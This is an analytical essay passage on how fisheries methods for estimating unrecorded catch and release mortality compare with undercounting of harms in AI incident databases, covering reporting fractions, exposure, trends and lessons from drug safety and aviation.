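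Differences in use complicate these comparisons, as they do for AI. A database may have few reports about a drug because few people take it. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) adjusted for use by comparing, for two eye treatments, the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively looked for them. Nobody could do the same for most AI harms today, because companies seldom publish how much people use a particular system for a particular purpose.

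Aviation, which McGregor took as a model for the AI Incident Database, also has gaps in its published record. Kolomiiets cites an industry finding that only 57% of 269 commercial air accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report. The industry already knew about these accidents, so the figure measures how often investigators published a final report, not how many accidents went unnoticed.

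Driverless car crashes have the most complete official record of any AI harm that Mengesha and colleagues examined. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report a crash if the automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash met certain conditions, such as setting off an airbag or putting someone in hospital. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 matching reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They treat this record as authoritative and don't estimate how many crashes are missing from it. The record also contains some duplicates, because more than one company may report the same crash. A mandatory record is probably much more complete than a collection of news stories, but the hospital results are a reason not to assume that it includes every crash.

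### Borrowing a reporting fraction for AI scams

Mengesha and colleagues did borrow a reporting fraction from another field once, to estimate how many Americans lose money to investment scams that use AI-generated video, images or voices. Their figures for 2025 cover an enormous range:

| What the figure counts | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 21 |
| Investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI | about 4,400 |
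| All complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud | about 62,000 |
| Estimated victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud | about 1.24 million |

Dividing the 21 entries by the 4,400 complaints doesn't give a reporting fraction, because one entry can describe a scam with many victims. Mengesha and colleagues used the 62,000 complaints because the FBI particularly associates this kind of fraud with AI-generated media. They then multiplied by 20, on the basis that only about one fraud victim in 20 complains to the authorities.

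That ratio comes from *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021), which uses surveys of American consumers from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends, but most of them went to the seller or their bank. Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

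Complaint rates for individual types of fraud vary widely around the average. Around 20% of people who fell for debt-relief scams complained to one of these bodies, compared with less than 1% of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. The 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency fraud would imply about 310,000 victims if 20% of victims complained, and 6.2 million if 1% did.

The size of the losses suggests that 4.8% is too low for this type of fraud. The people who filed the 62,000 complaints lost $7.28 billion, or about $117,000 each. Someone who loses that much is probably far more likely to contact the authorities than someone who buys useless diet pills. If there were 1.24 million victims and they lost as much on average, the total would be about $145 billion in one year. The estimate could be right only if the victims who didn't complain lost much less than those who did.

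Even an accurate count of fraud victims wouldn't show how many of the scams used AI. The 4,400 complaints that mentioned AI are probably too few, because a victim who hears a convincing fake voice has no reason to suspect it. The 62,000 presumably include some scams run entirely by people. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimate as low and point out that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved AI-generated media.

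## When an undercount leads to wrong conclusions

Some conclusions don't depend on what share of the catch or of AI harms the records cover, as long as that share stays the same from year to year. If the share changes, people can mistake a change in record-keeping for a change in the fish or the harm.

### Why a constant gap can cancel out

Suppose assessors have only the recorded catch in tonnes and a relative index from a research survey. The simplest population models connect the two through an equation for the stock:

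next year's stock = stock + r × stock × (1 − stock ÷ K) − catch

K is the largest stock the waters can support, and r is how fast the stock grows when it is small. The index is proportional to the stock, but nobody knows the proportion in advance. A computer tries different values of r, K and the proportion until the predicted index matches the survey.

If the records cover a constant share, q, of the catch, the model estimates a stock q times the real size. When the stock, K and the catch are all multiplied by q, the equation still balances, because the stock divided by K stays the same. The index fits equally well with a different constant of proportionality. A stock of this smaller size, from which crews took only the recorded catch, would therefore produce exactly the same data.

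Suppose the real stock is 10,000 tonnes, crews catch 2,000 tonnes and the records cover 80% of that. The recorded catch is 1,600 tonnes and the model estimates a stock of 8,000 tonnes. Both figures are a fifth too low, but the harvest rate (catch divided by stock) is 20% either way. A manager who wants a 20% harvest rate would set a limit of 1,600 tonnes. If crews record 1,600 tonnes and kill another 400 without recording them, they take 20% of the real stock, as the manager intended.

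The errors stop cancelling when q changes. Suppose q drops to 0.5 because crews start throwing back more fish, and the limit stays at 1,600 tonnes. The true catch is then 1,600 ÷ 0.5 = 3,200 tonnes, or 32% of the stock. If q instead rises to 1, perhaps because every boat now carries a camera, the same limit holds the harvest rate to 16%, and crews miss out on 400 tonnes they could have taken under the manager's target.

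### Testing the idea on simulated fish

Rudd and Branch, in *Does Unreported Catch Lead to Overfishing?*, tested this with a simulated population whose true size they knew. They generated a catch record and an abundance index, distorted the catch record in several ways, and fitted a more flexible version of the model above. Whenever the record was too low, the model on average underestimated the population, K and the largest sustainable catch. When the record was too high, it overestimated the sustainable catch, which is the more dangerous mistake.

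According to the University of Washington's *Missing fish catch data not necessarily a problem new study says* (2016), managers could still fish the simulated stock sustainably if the misreporting was constant. If it grew or shrank over time, they took too many fish or too few. Branch became interested in the question while helping manage southern bluefin tuna. Scientists discovered that crews had greatly under-reported their catches, and he expected the corrected model to show a stock in much worse shape, but the outlook improved. A stock that had withstood larger catches was presumably larger or more productive than anyone had thought.

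Rudd and Branch say the result applies only where managers set a total catch limit and have both catch records and an abundance index. Without a survey, managers can't see the trend in abundance.

Kerr, Weston and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Impact of Inaccurate Catch Information on New England Groundfish Management*, ran a similar test for Gulf of Maine cod, using a model that tracks fish by age. They assumed that crews discarded extra cod equal to 50%, 125% or 200% of the recorded catch, and simulated each case 100 times over 36 years. When the undercount was constant, the model underestimated the spawning stock by 32% in the mildest case and 67% in the worst. The records in those cases cover two-thirds and one-third of the catch, so the simple equation predicts almost the same errors. The estimated fishing rate was about right. The model usually classified the stock's status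 correctly too, because the threshold for calling it overfished shrank along with the estimate of its size.

The results were worse when the undercount began partway through, in 2015. The assessments performed well for 10 to 15 years and then deteriorated. In the version with a steady natural death rate, the model showed no overfishing in any scenario by the end, although the simulated fleet was overfishing in every scenario with missing catch.

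The one warning sign was that, as new data came in, the model kept lowering its estimates of how many spawning fish there had been in earlier years. Assessors call this a retrospective pattern, and it appeared when the undercount changed but not when it was constant. It is easy to misread because repeated downward corrections suggest that the estimates are too high, but in this simulation they were too low.

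Even a constant undercount did some harm. With 200% extra catch, the true fishing rate reached about 0.47, against a target of at most 0.14. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to fishing above the target, so the low limit evidently didn't offset the unrecorded catch in their simulation the way it does in the simple example. The assessment correctly showed overfishing, but the rule for setting limits didn't stop it. Undercounts below 50% did less harm, largely because the target was already cautious.

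### Four American assessments with revised catches

In 2018, NOAA Fisheries switched from telephone to mail surveys and revised its recreational catch estimates back to 1981, which made a real test possible. Shertzer, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Recreational sector is the dominant source of fishing mortality for oceanic fishes*, ran four assessments from the US south-east coast with the old recreational figures and again with the revised ones, keeping everything else the same.

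| Stock | Effect on estimated biomass | Effect on status in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| Black sea bass | Large increase | Became overfished, with overfishing |
| Red grouper | Large increase | Fishing rate well above its threshold |
| Vermilion snapper | Increase | Overfishing |
| Blueline tilefish | Little change until the last two years | Fishing rate much closer to its threshold |

For most of the period, the results fit the theory. Biomass estimates rose, the thresholds rose with them, and each stock's status hardly changed. The largest differences came in the final years, which matter most because managers use them to set the next limits.

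One reason is that the correction varied over time. The revision multiplied the estimated number of private-boat trips by 2.24 on average, but the yearly factor ranged from 1.74 to 3.00. Anglers' share of landings also grew. Across the 22 species that Shertzer and colleagues examined, it was 71% over the whole period and 76% in the second half.

If anglers take a growing share of the fish, the total undercount grows even when the undercount of their own catch is constant. Suppose the records cover all of the commercial catch but only half of the recreational catch. When anglers take 40% of the fish, the records cover 80% of the total. When anglers take 80%, the records cover only 60%. The undercount in the model's catch data has then doubled from 20% to 40%.

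The new conclusions about black sea bass and vermilion snapper may change, because Shertzer and colleagues used estimates from the original mail survey, and NOAA Fisheries has since lowered those estimates.

Assessors also have to decide how to include fish that die after release. *Modeling Discards in Stock Assessments* (2021), a paper on red grouper in the Gulf of Mexico, describes three common methods. Assessors can add dead discards to the landings, treat them as the catch of a separate fleet, or model how likely fishers are to keep a fish they catch. The first method assumes that discards and landings have the same mix of sizes, which is often false. If assessors used it for the New Zealand snapper that die after release from private boats, they would get the total weight right but estimate about 172,000 deaths instead of 477,000, and they would get the ages of the fish wrong.

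### Would fewer discards save the red snapper season?

Gentner, the anglers' advocate, gives South Atlantic red snapper as the main example of inflated discard figures. In NMFS Southeast Fisheries Science Center's *SEDAR73 Red Snapper* (2022), scientists at NOAA Fisheries tested how much such an error would matter by rerunning the assessment after halving the discards from private boats, charter boats and the shore in every year. They stressed that the halved figures were hypothetical and that managers should not use them to set limits.

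| | Original discards | Discards halved |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing rate, relative to its limit | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Spawning stock, relative to its benchmark | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Young fish joining the stock each year, in projections | 718,000 | 483,000 |

The stock was still overfished, and people were still overfishing it. The original assessment put deaths among released fish at about 571,000 a year. Even if the true number were half that, those deaths would have to fall by about another 60% to end overfishing.

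The last row helps to answer an objection from Gentner, who asks how the stock could have recovered if discards were so high. In the model, a higher discard figure implies that more young fish join the stock each year, so the stock could have recovered despite heavy discarding.

Gentner still has an argument, because the test covers only an error of the same proportion in every year, and some of the gaps he found between federal and state surveys were much larger than twofold. If the overcount has grown over time, the recent fishing rate could be badly wrong. Gentner also quotes a letter in which Florida objects that nobody has data on the ages or lengths of the dead discards. Without these data, assessors have to make assumptions about which fish died.

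The stock's current status is in dispute. That assessment covered only the years up to 2019, and Gentner says the stock is no longer overfished or undergoing overfishing. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Final Step for Better Data and More Fishing Opportunities* (2026) puts the stock's biomass at its highest in history. But a statement published by Saving Seafood (2026) said that overfishing had cut the stock to 11% of its historical abundance and that the rebuilding plan runs until 2044. SEDAR, the programme that organises assessments in the region, says in its *Project Description* that a new assessment will use data up to 2024. It has scheduled the review for 15 to 18 December 2026.

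Managers have had to act without it. In May 2026, NOAA Fisheries issued permits that exempted anglers in four states from some of the federal red snapper rules. Commercial fishing groups sued, the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2026) heard in June. Saving Seafood's *The Longest Atlantic Red Snapper Season in Years Is on Hold* (2026) had reported in late May that the season was delayed. The commercial season closed on 24 August under a limit of 102,951 pounds, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Commercial Closure for Red Snapper in South Atlantic Federal Waters* (2026).

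### When missing deaths hardly matter

Adding the missing deaths to the Pacific halibut assessment gave nearly the same result. The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC) had never counted halibut that died after anglers released them. Estimates from two Alaskan areas suggested that these deaths equalled about 2% to 3% of the fish that anglers kept. IPHC (2013) applied a larger correction, adding 5% to recreational removals in all years, and found "no appreciable change" in the estimated spawning stock.

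Doubling the halibut that other fisheries caught by accident raised the estimate for 2014 by just over 8 million pounds, or about 4%. Nobody knew the ratio of males to females in the commercial catch, and this uncertainty mattered more. Changing the relevant assumption by 10% in either direction moved the estimate across a range of 50 million pounds. For this stock, sampling the sex of landed fish was a better use of money than counting released ones.

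The halibut result depends on the missing deaths being few and the correction being constant. IPHC warned that the effects might differ if the changes in accidental catch varied over time. In some recreational fisheries, deaths after release may equal or exceed landings, according to Shepherd and Terceiro, in *The Role of Catch-and-Release Mortality Estimates in the Assessment of Marine Fish*.

### Three ways for an incident count to change

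The number of recorded AI incidents is the product of exposure, harm per unit of exposure and the fraction of harms reported. If that fraction is constant, it cancels out when we compare two years, but not when we calculate the risk in one year. In the fishery, the missing catch lowers the estimated stock too, so the harvest rate is still correct. AI researchers have to estimate exposure separately, from figures such as the number of users, so missing incidents lower the harm count but not the exposure estimate. If a database records 2% of harms every year, the calculated harm per user is always 50 times too low, although its percentage change from year to year is correct.

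Suppose exposure triples and harm per unit of exposure falls to 0.57 of its earlier level. The total harm is then 3 × 0.57 = 1.7 times as high. What happens to the record depends on the reporting fraction:

| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Reporting fraction | Actual harm | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 0.57 | Unchanged | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| × 3 | × 0.57 | × 0.5 | × 1.7 | × 0.85 |
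| × 1.5 | × 0.57 | × 2 | × 0.85 | × 1.7 |

In the second row, the record falls by about 15% while harm rises by 70%. In the third, harm falls by about 15%, but the record is the same as in the first row.

The overall reporting fraction can also change even when the fraction for each type of harm stays constant, as it did with commercial and recreational catches. Suppose a database records 90% of driverless car crashes and 1% of harms from bad medical advice. In the first year there are 100 crashes and 1,000 harms from bad advice, so the database records 90 + 10 = 100 incidents. The next year there are 100 crashes and 3,000 harms from bad advice, so it records 90 + 30 = 120. The recorded total grows by 20% while the actual total nearly triples. Calculating a separate trend for each type of harm avoids this problem.

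### Are chatbots becoming safer per conversation?

Mengesha and colleagues do separate harms by type. For each one, they estimate how exposure and harm per unit of exposure have changed, and use the two trends to put it in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

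A harm is called unclassifiable if one of the trends can't be established. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams fall into this category because attackers don't announce how many people they target, and failed attacks go unreported.

The paper classifies bad chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm as mitigating. It estimates that relevant conversations tripled between 2024 and 2025, while bad replies rose by a factor of about 1.7. Bad replies per conversation therefore fell to 1.7 ÷ 3 = 0.57 of their earlier level. The paper prints this as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the ratio (3 ÷ 1.7 is about 1.76), but 0.55 is close to the 0.56 that the unrounded growth factors give.

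Mengesha and colleagues tested the classification with a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a probability of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. "Mitigating" is therefore only moderately more likely than not. It also doesn't mean that harm is falling, since on the same estimates chatbots gave 1.6 million more bad replies in 2025 than in 2024.

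Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a stable bias affects both years and cancels out. That is true for some of their inputs. If twice as many users as OpenAI estimates had such conversations in both years, both totals would double and the trend would stay the same. But they also assumed that the share of replies that were bad fell from 60% to 8% over the course of 2025. An error in the 60% wouldn't cancel out, because it affects all of 2024 but only part of 2025.

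OpenAI's tests with clinicians suggest that the earlier share may have been nearer 17%. If so, and if the number of users grew steadily, harm per conversation fell by about 16% instead of 44%. The estimates of harm could be off by a factor of two, so a fall that small would be hard to distinguish from no change.

### Press attention and familiarity

Press attention can raise the reporting fraction. When AI is in the news, editors want stories about it, readers recognise similar cases, and more people submit articles to a database. The fraction can fall as a type of incident becomes familiar. The first lawyer to cite a judgment that a chatbot invented makes headlines, but the five-hundredth may get no coverage.

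If people report a type of harm more as it gains attention and less as it becomes familiar, recorded cases can peak long before the harm does. Suppose the harm doubles each year, from 1,000 cases to 2,000 to 4,000, while the fraction reported goes from 2% to 4% and then down to 1%. The database records 20 cases, then 80, then 40. Someone who looked only at the database would think the problem had grown rapidly and was now coming under control.

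In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of press attention on the AI Incident Database. They built an incident index from that database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as counts of banned accounts. They compared it with a usage index based on the number of users, the volume of use and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by roughly 100% a year and the usage index by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level.

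Trout and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per use, though they call the evidence descriptive and the incident index weak. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated after leaving out one or two data series, which is good evidence that no single series accounts for the fall. But if the reporting fraction had also fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level across the whole index, harm per use wouldn't have fallen at all, and leaving out one series at a time wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

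In the AI Incident Database, incidents relative to business spending on AI fell by 91% over two years. Company disclosures seem unlikely to show such a large fall, because they probably have the opposite bias, since a company that spends more on detecting misuse finds more of it. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. The two comparisons use different measures of usage and cover different periods, but the difference is what one would expect if companies were detecting a growing share of misuse and the news was covering a shrinking share of harm.

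## Does the comparison between fishing and AI hold?

The case for comparing fish counts with AI incident counts has five steps:

1. A count of landed fish leaves out fish that die after release.
2. Those deaths are numerous, and the fish that die differ from the fish that people land.
3. AI incident databases leave out harms through a similar selection.
4. Their totals therefore understate the harm that AI does.
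5. The methods that correct fish counts can therefore correct incident counts.

The evidence about fish does little to support the claims about AI, since incident databases would still miss harms even if every released snapper survived. The paper's argument relies on fishing most in its last step, which is also its weakest.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare), but not from fishing. The closest work is *IUU+DB* (2026), which uses language models to build a global incident database of illegal fishing, seafood fraud and labour abuse. It applies incident databases to fishing, rather than lessons from fishing to AI. It cites a separate 2009 estimate of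 the scale of illegal fishing, 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, which could not have come from counting incidents.

### Unrecorded deaths that managers already expect

A landed count leaves out released fish by definition, but many catch records cover more than landings. In New Zealand, commercial vessels must report every fish they catch and return, according to the trade site Aquafeed. Since 2020, charter operators there have also had to record the snapper they catch and the snapper they keep. Released fish go unrecorded mostly when private anglers catch them.

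Managers can also allow for deaths that nobody records. Maggs and colleagues put the annual limit for snapper in SNA 1 at 8,050 tonnes. Of this, 4,500 tonnes go to commercial fishing, 3,050 to recreational landings and 50 to customary fishing. The other 450 tonnes cover all remaining deaths, including those from illegal fishing and those of released fish. LegaSea's *Is there a data gap that compulsory recreational reporting would fix?* (2026) argues that this allowance adequately covers the roughly 250 tonnes of snapper that die after anglers release them, so the new research reveals no gap.

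LegaSea is right that managers haven't ignored these deaths. It is less clear whether the 450-tonne allowance, which Maggs and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary", is enough. Recreational fishing accounts for 248 tonnes of it. The remaining 202 tonnes, about 4.5% of the commercial limit, must cover illegal fishing and every snapper that the commercial fleet kills without landing.

AI has no equivalent of the 8,050 tonnes. No regulator limits the total harm that chatbots may do in a year, so there is nothing to subtract an allowance from. But companies may still deal with harms that never reach a public database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI providers screen conversations with automated filters, then review their logs for problems the filters missed. A provider could find and fix a dangerous type of reply without any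 incident being made public.

### Does a released fish have a known chance of dying?

Snapper in SNA 1 fit the second step well, because the landed count misses 27% of the deaths by number and most of the missing fish are undersized. Pacific halibut don't fit it, since deaths after release added only 2% to 3% to what anglers kept. In the European stocks that Radford and colleagues studied, anglers released 10% to 67% of the catch, depending on the stock. Each fishery therefore needs its own estimate of missing deaths.

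One objection is that a released fish has a measured chance of dying, while an unreported AI failure has no measured chance of hurting anyone. The chance of dying has been measured for snapper, but not for fish in general. *Impairment indicators for predicting delayed mortality in black sea bass* says that scientists know little about how many discarded fish die in most species, and that fish can die weeks after release. Radford and colleagues had studies of survival after recreational release for all but four species, but most of their death rates for commercial discards were cautious assumptions of 100%.

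The two fields still differ greatly, because researchers can't ethically give people dangerous medical advice to see how many fall ill. Researchers haven't measured the chance of harm, but they could do so by comparing people who have already received good advice with people who have received bad advice.

A related objection is that many released fish live and many AI failures hurt nobody. This would be a problem if the comparison treated every failure as a harm, but fisheries scientists use a release mortality rate because many fish survive. A similar rate is needed for AI, the share of bad replies that cause harm, and it can't be derived from fishing data.

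### Do databases select cases the way anglers do?

Anglers choose which fish to keep mainly by size, so the fish missing from the count are fairly predictable. No single rule like this determines which AI harms become public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. OpenAI's products may do more harm, but they also have many users and get a lot of press coverage.

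Anglers also know which fish they have put back. Only some missing AI cases are known in this way, because others were never logged or never traced to an AI system. The closest equivalent of a returned fish is a submission that a database's editors reject. McGregor and colleagues give the example of facial recognition at checkpoints that Palestinians pass through. The people running the checkpoints might do the same harm without the software, in which case the database's definition would exclude it. Editors often reject submissions because no harm has happened yet or because AI didn't cause it, so rejected submissions are poor evidence of missing AI harm.

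AI providers can log every conversation, but New Zealand's commercial and charter boats also have to record the fish they return, so the providers' advantage over fisheries is smaller than it seems. Although a chatbot log contains far more detail than a charter skipper's form, it doesn't show whether the user followed the advice or what happened afterwards, just as the form doesn't show whether the snapper lived.

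Logs also help only if someone recognises the problem in them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Harm to someone at home should be harder for a monitor to detect than a fault in the service, and Sidhu and colleagues think providers may be unable to detect some widely spread harms at all. Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted developers' internal data to find out how often AI systems scheme, but the same data would be less useful for finding out how many people were hurt.

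Some AI harms never form a distinct case that anyone could select. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives the gradual loss of human creativity as an example. The ICES list of fishing deaths includes a similarly elusive category, fish that die because fishing damaged their habitat, but scientists can at least express those deaths in the same unit as the others.

### Harms that cannot be weighed

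We can't say a total is too low unless we know what it is a total of. Snapper can be counted or weighed, but a wrongful arrest, a fake nude image and a fatal crash have no common unit. This is a strong objection to any single figure for AI harm.

Fisheries have a milder version of the problem because the right unit depends on the purpose of the count. Someone concerned about suffering, the subject of *Fish welfare in a changing world*, might count every released fish, including the survivors, and treat small and large fish equally. A stock assessor would count only the deaths and care about each fish's size and age.

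Fisheries managers also assess snapper and cod separately, and they don't need a combined total to decide whether people are catching too many snapper. AI researchers can likewise count each type of harm separately, though Sidhu and colleagues list where one case ends and another begins as an open problem.

Even within one type of harm, a database can contain too many cases as well as too few. It can include duplicates, unproven allegations, and events that may not be AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that three of the incidents it cites might not qualify, depending on the definition.

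Suppose that driverless cars kill 20 people in a year, and that 10,000 people fall ill after following a chatbot's medical advice. A database records every death, adds four duplicates by mistake, and records 30 of the illnesses. Its total is 54 instead of 10,020, but its count of driverless car deaths is 24, which is 20% too high. Anyone comparing the 24 recorded deaths with the 30 recorded illnesses would conclude that the two problems are about equally common.

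Incident databases therefore very likely understate AI harm as a whole, but we can't assume they understate every category of it. The best evidence for this comes from AI itself and from fields such as healthcare, where researchers have measured how many cases go unreported, and the comparison with snapper adds almost nothing to it.

### Two services with the same number of incidents

Suppose two medical chatbots, Alder and Birch, each have 50 incidents in a public database. Alder's users are nurses who check what they read, and its provider keeps every conversation. Birch's users seldom question an answer, and its provider keeps no logs. The equal counts therefore don't show which service does more harm.

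We can't tell from the 50 incidents whether Birch does more harm than Alder, or how much more. There is reason to suspect it does, because its record is probably less complete. Its users would notice fewer mistakes and have less evidence to show a journalist. They would probably also act on more of the bad advice. But Alder's logs raise the reporting fraction only if someone reads them and makes the results public. If Alder's provider keeps its findings secret while Birch's angry customers go to the newspapers, Birch could have the more complete record.

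The answer also depends on how much people use each service. These figures are invented, but they fit the 50 recorded incidents:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Reporting fraction | 50% | 5% |
| Actual harms | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations | 1 million | 100 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 100 | 10 |

Here Birch causes ten times as much harm in total, but a conversation with Alder is ten times as likely to hurt someone. A regulator deciding where to send investigators might care more about total harm, while a patient choosing a chatbot might care more about the risk per conversation.

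Real services rarely come with such a table, and it isn't always obvious what to count as use. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers three options for AI in hospitals: every output of a model, every clinical decision that AI informs, or every patient visit in which AI is active. Each would give a different rate for the same harms. Even a good rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harms. To show that, we would need to compare these patients with patients whose doctors didn't use AI.

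We can conclude from the equal totals only that each service caused at least 50 harms, provided that the entries are genuine and separate. Alder's provider could estimate the service's reporting fraction by taking a random sample of conversations, contacting the users and checking which harms had reached the database. But there would be no good reason to apply that fraction to Birch, whose users and records are so different.

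If two fleets each landed 50 tonnes and only one carried observers, fisheries managers could put observers on the other fleet next season and use a research survey to see whether the fish were becoming scarcer. Birch is a harder case. Its provider could start keeping logs, but the old conversations are gone, and no equivalent survey would reveal the harm they did.

### Borrowing the method but not the numbers

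Even if AI incident databases understate harm, fisheries methods may not be able to correct them, because we can know that a total is too low without having any way to find the right one.

Multiplying the number of failures by the share that cause harm works for AI too, but the fisheries' numbers can't be reused. The 22% death rate for snapper depends on hooks and water depth, and it doesn't apply even to other fish.

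Stock assessment models don't carry over to AI either, because they rely on fishing leaving fewer fish in the sea. Surveying the remaining fish lets assessors check the catch record without relying on what anglers say. Most AI harms, such as false arrests, don't deplete anything that researchers could survey in this way.

### What other fields capture better

Disease surveillance, the model that Mengesha and colleagues chose, deals with exposure and with changes over time better than fishing does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts each type of harm into one of six phases, which run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. Public health agencies used similar phases during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to act on incomplete case counts.

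Abraham and colleagues tried this on driverless cars in California, where companies must report collisions and the state records the miles driven. The AI Incident Database listed only 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports came an average of 170 days late, and 57% of the months had no recorded incidents. They concluded that statistical models couldn't determine the risk on their own and that experts should combine the models with other knowledge to choose a phase.

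Exposure was much harder to measure for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the popularity of eight open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave less weight to older activity. That is a weak substitute for the number of people scammers target. In disease surveillance, a laboratory test can often confirm an infection, but AI researchers have no test to confirm that a chatbot changed someone's mind.

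Drug safety is a better model than fishing for deciding what caused a harm. A swallowed hook leaves little doubt about why a snapper died, but a patient who falls ill after taking a medicine might have fallen ill anyway. Specialists therefore assess reports one at a time. A common method is the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions, such as whether the reaction eased when the patient stopped taking the drug. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes an AI system for making such assessments.

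Similar questions would suit many AI incidents, particularly those involving mental health. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites American reporting systems for drugs and vaccines as examples and calls such a system a critical first step for AI. But every pill of a given drug should be the same, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Drug databases also miss most reactions, so copying them wouldn't solve the undercount.

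Aviation is the best model for learning from near misses. They don't matter to a fish stock assessor, but a near-collision between two planes can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Sidhu and colleagues say that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Aviation can also get a high share of incidents reported. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute.

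Those results depend on institutions that AI lacks. Richards and colleagues point out that aviation has specialist investigators, whereas AI incident databases depend mainly on the media. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from the companies and people responsible, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one by March 2025. According to a note on the database's website, AI also differs from aviation because it can fail in settings and ways that nobody foresaw.

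Criminologists have long studied crimes that never reach police records. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) apply criminology to misbehaving AI agents, and they acknowledge that their evidence depends on what organisations disclose.

The comparison with fishing is most useful where failures are easier to count than harms. A drug-safety report starts with a patient who is already ill, and an accident investigation starts with a crash or a near miss. A study of release mortality starts with all the fish that anglers put back, most of which look healthy, and estimates how many will die. Chatbot providers are in much the same position, since they can find bad replies in their logs far more easily than they can find the people who acted on those replies.

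## Ways to count more of the harm

Fisheries managers know that they can't count every dead fish. They can assume a number for the missing deaths, make people report more of their catch, ban discards, put cameras on boats or survey the public. Each of these has a possible counterpart for AI.

### Setting aside 450 tonnes

New Zealand's 450-tonne allowance for unrecorded snapper deaths in SNA 1 is exactly a tenth of the commercial limit, so it seems to come from a rule of thumb. Fisheries New Zealand (2024) proposed five options for a neighbouring stock, SNA 8, with commercial limits ranging from 1,600 to 2,600 tonnes, and the allowance was a tenth of the limit in each.

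The SNA 1 figure of 450 tonnes is also old. A table from the Ministry for Primary Industries (2013) gives the same figure for 2005. Since then, the combined allowance for recreational and customary catch has grown from 2,600 to 3,100 tonnes, and the higher size limit has forced anglers to put back more fish. The 450 tonnes presumably hasn't changed because the commercial limit is still 4,500 tonnes, but that makes little sense if fish released by anglers use up 55% of the 450 tonnes, as Maggs and colleagues calculate.

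Seafood New Zealand, which represents the commercial industry, calls the lack of information about recreational catch a critical data gap, since commercial crews must report their full catch. It adds that only about 2% of the commercial snapper catch is undersized, compared with more than half of the recreational catch. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the minimum size is 25 cm for commercial boats and 30 cm for anglers, and because, according to LegaSea, the 2% is a share of weight while the recreational figure is a share of the number of fish.

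LegaSea replies that the allowance already covers the deaths. LegaSea takes 2% of the commercial limit, or 90 tonnes, and assumes that all of those fish die. Adding 250 tonnes from recreational fishing gives 340 tonnes, which is 110 less than the allowance. LegaSea calls this the highest estimate of deaths, but the figure leaves out illegal catches, fish that die after escaping from trawls, fish released from the shore and released fish that predators eat. Those could easily come to more than 110 tonnes, though nobody has shown that they do.

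Managers would need better data, as Seafood New Zealand says, even if LegaSea is right that the allowance is large enough today. LegaSea itself says that full surveys of recreational harvest usually happen only every six or seven years because they are expensive. An allowance can't show whether deaths are rising. The new estimate of release deaths is higher than Holdsworth and Boyd's from 2008, but the allowance was 450 tonnes at the time of both estimates.

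A default allowance for unseen AI harm would have to work differently, because there is no limit on total harm to subtract it from. A regulator could use it to decide when to investigate. Suppose the regulator wants to investigate any medical chatbot that harms 100 people a year, and assumes that one harm in ten gets reported. It would then investigate after ten reports in a year.

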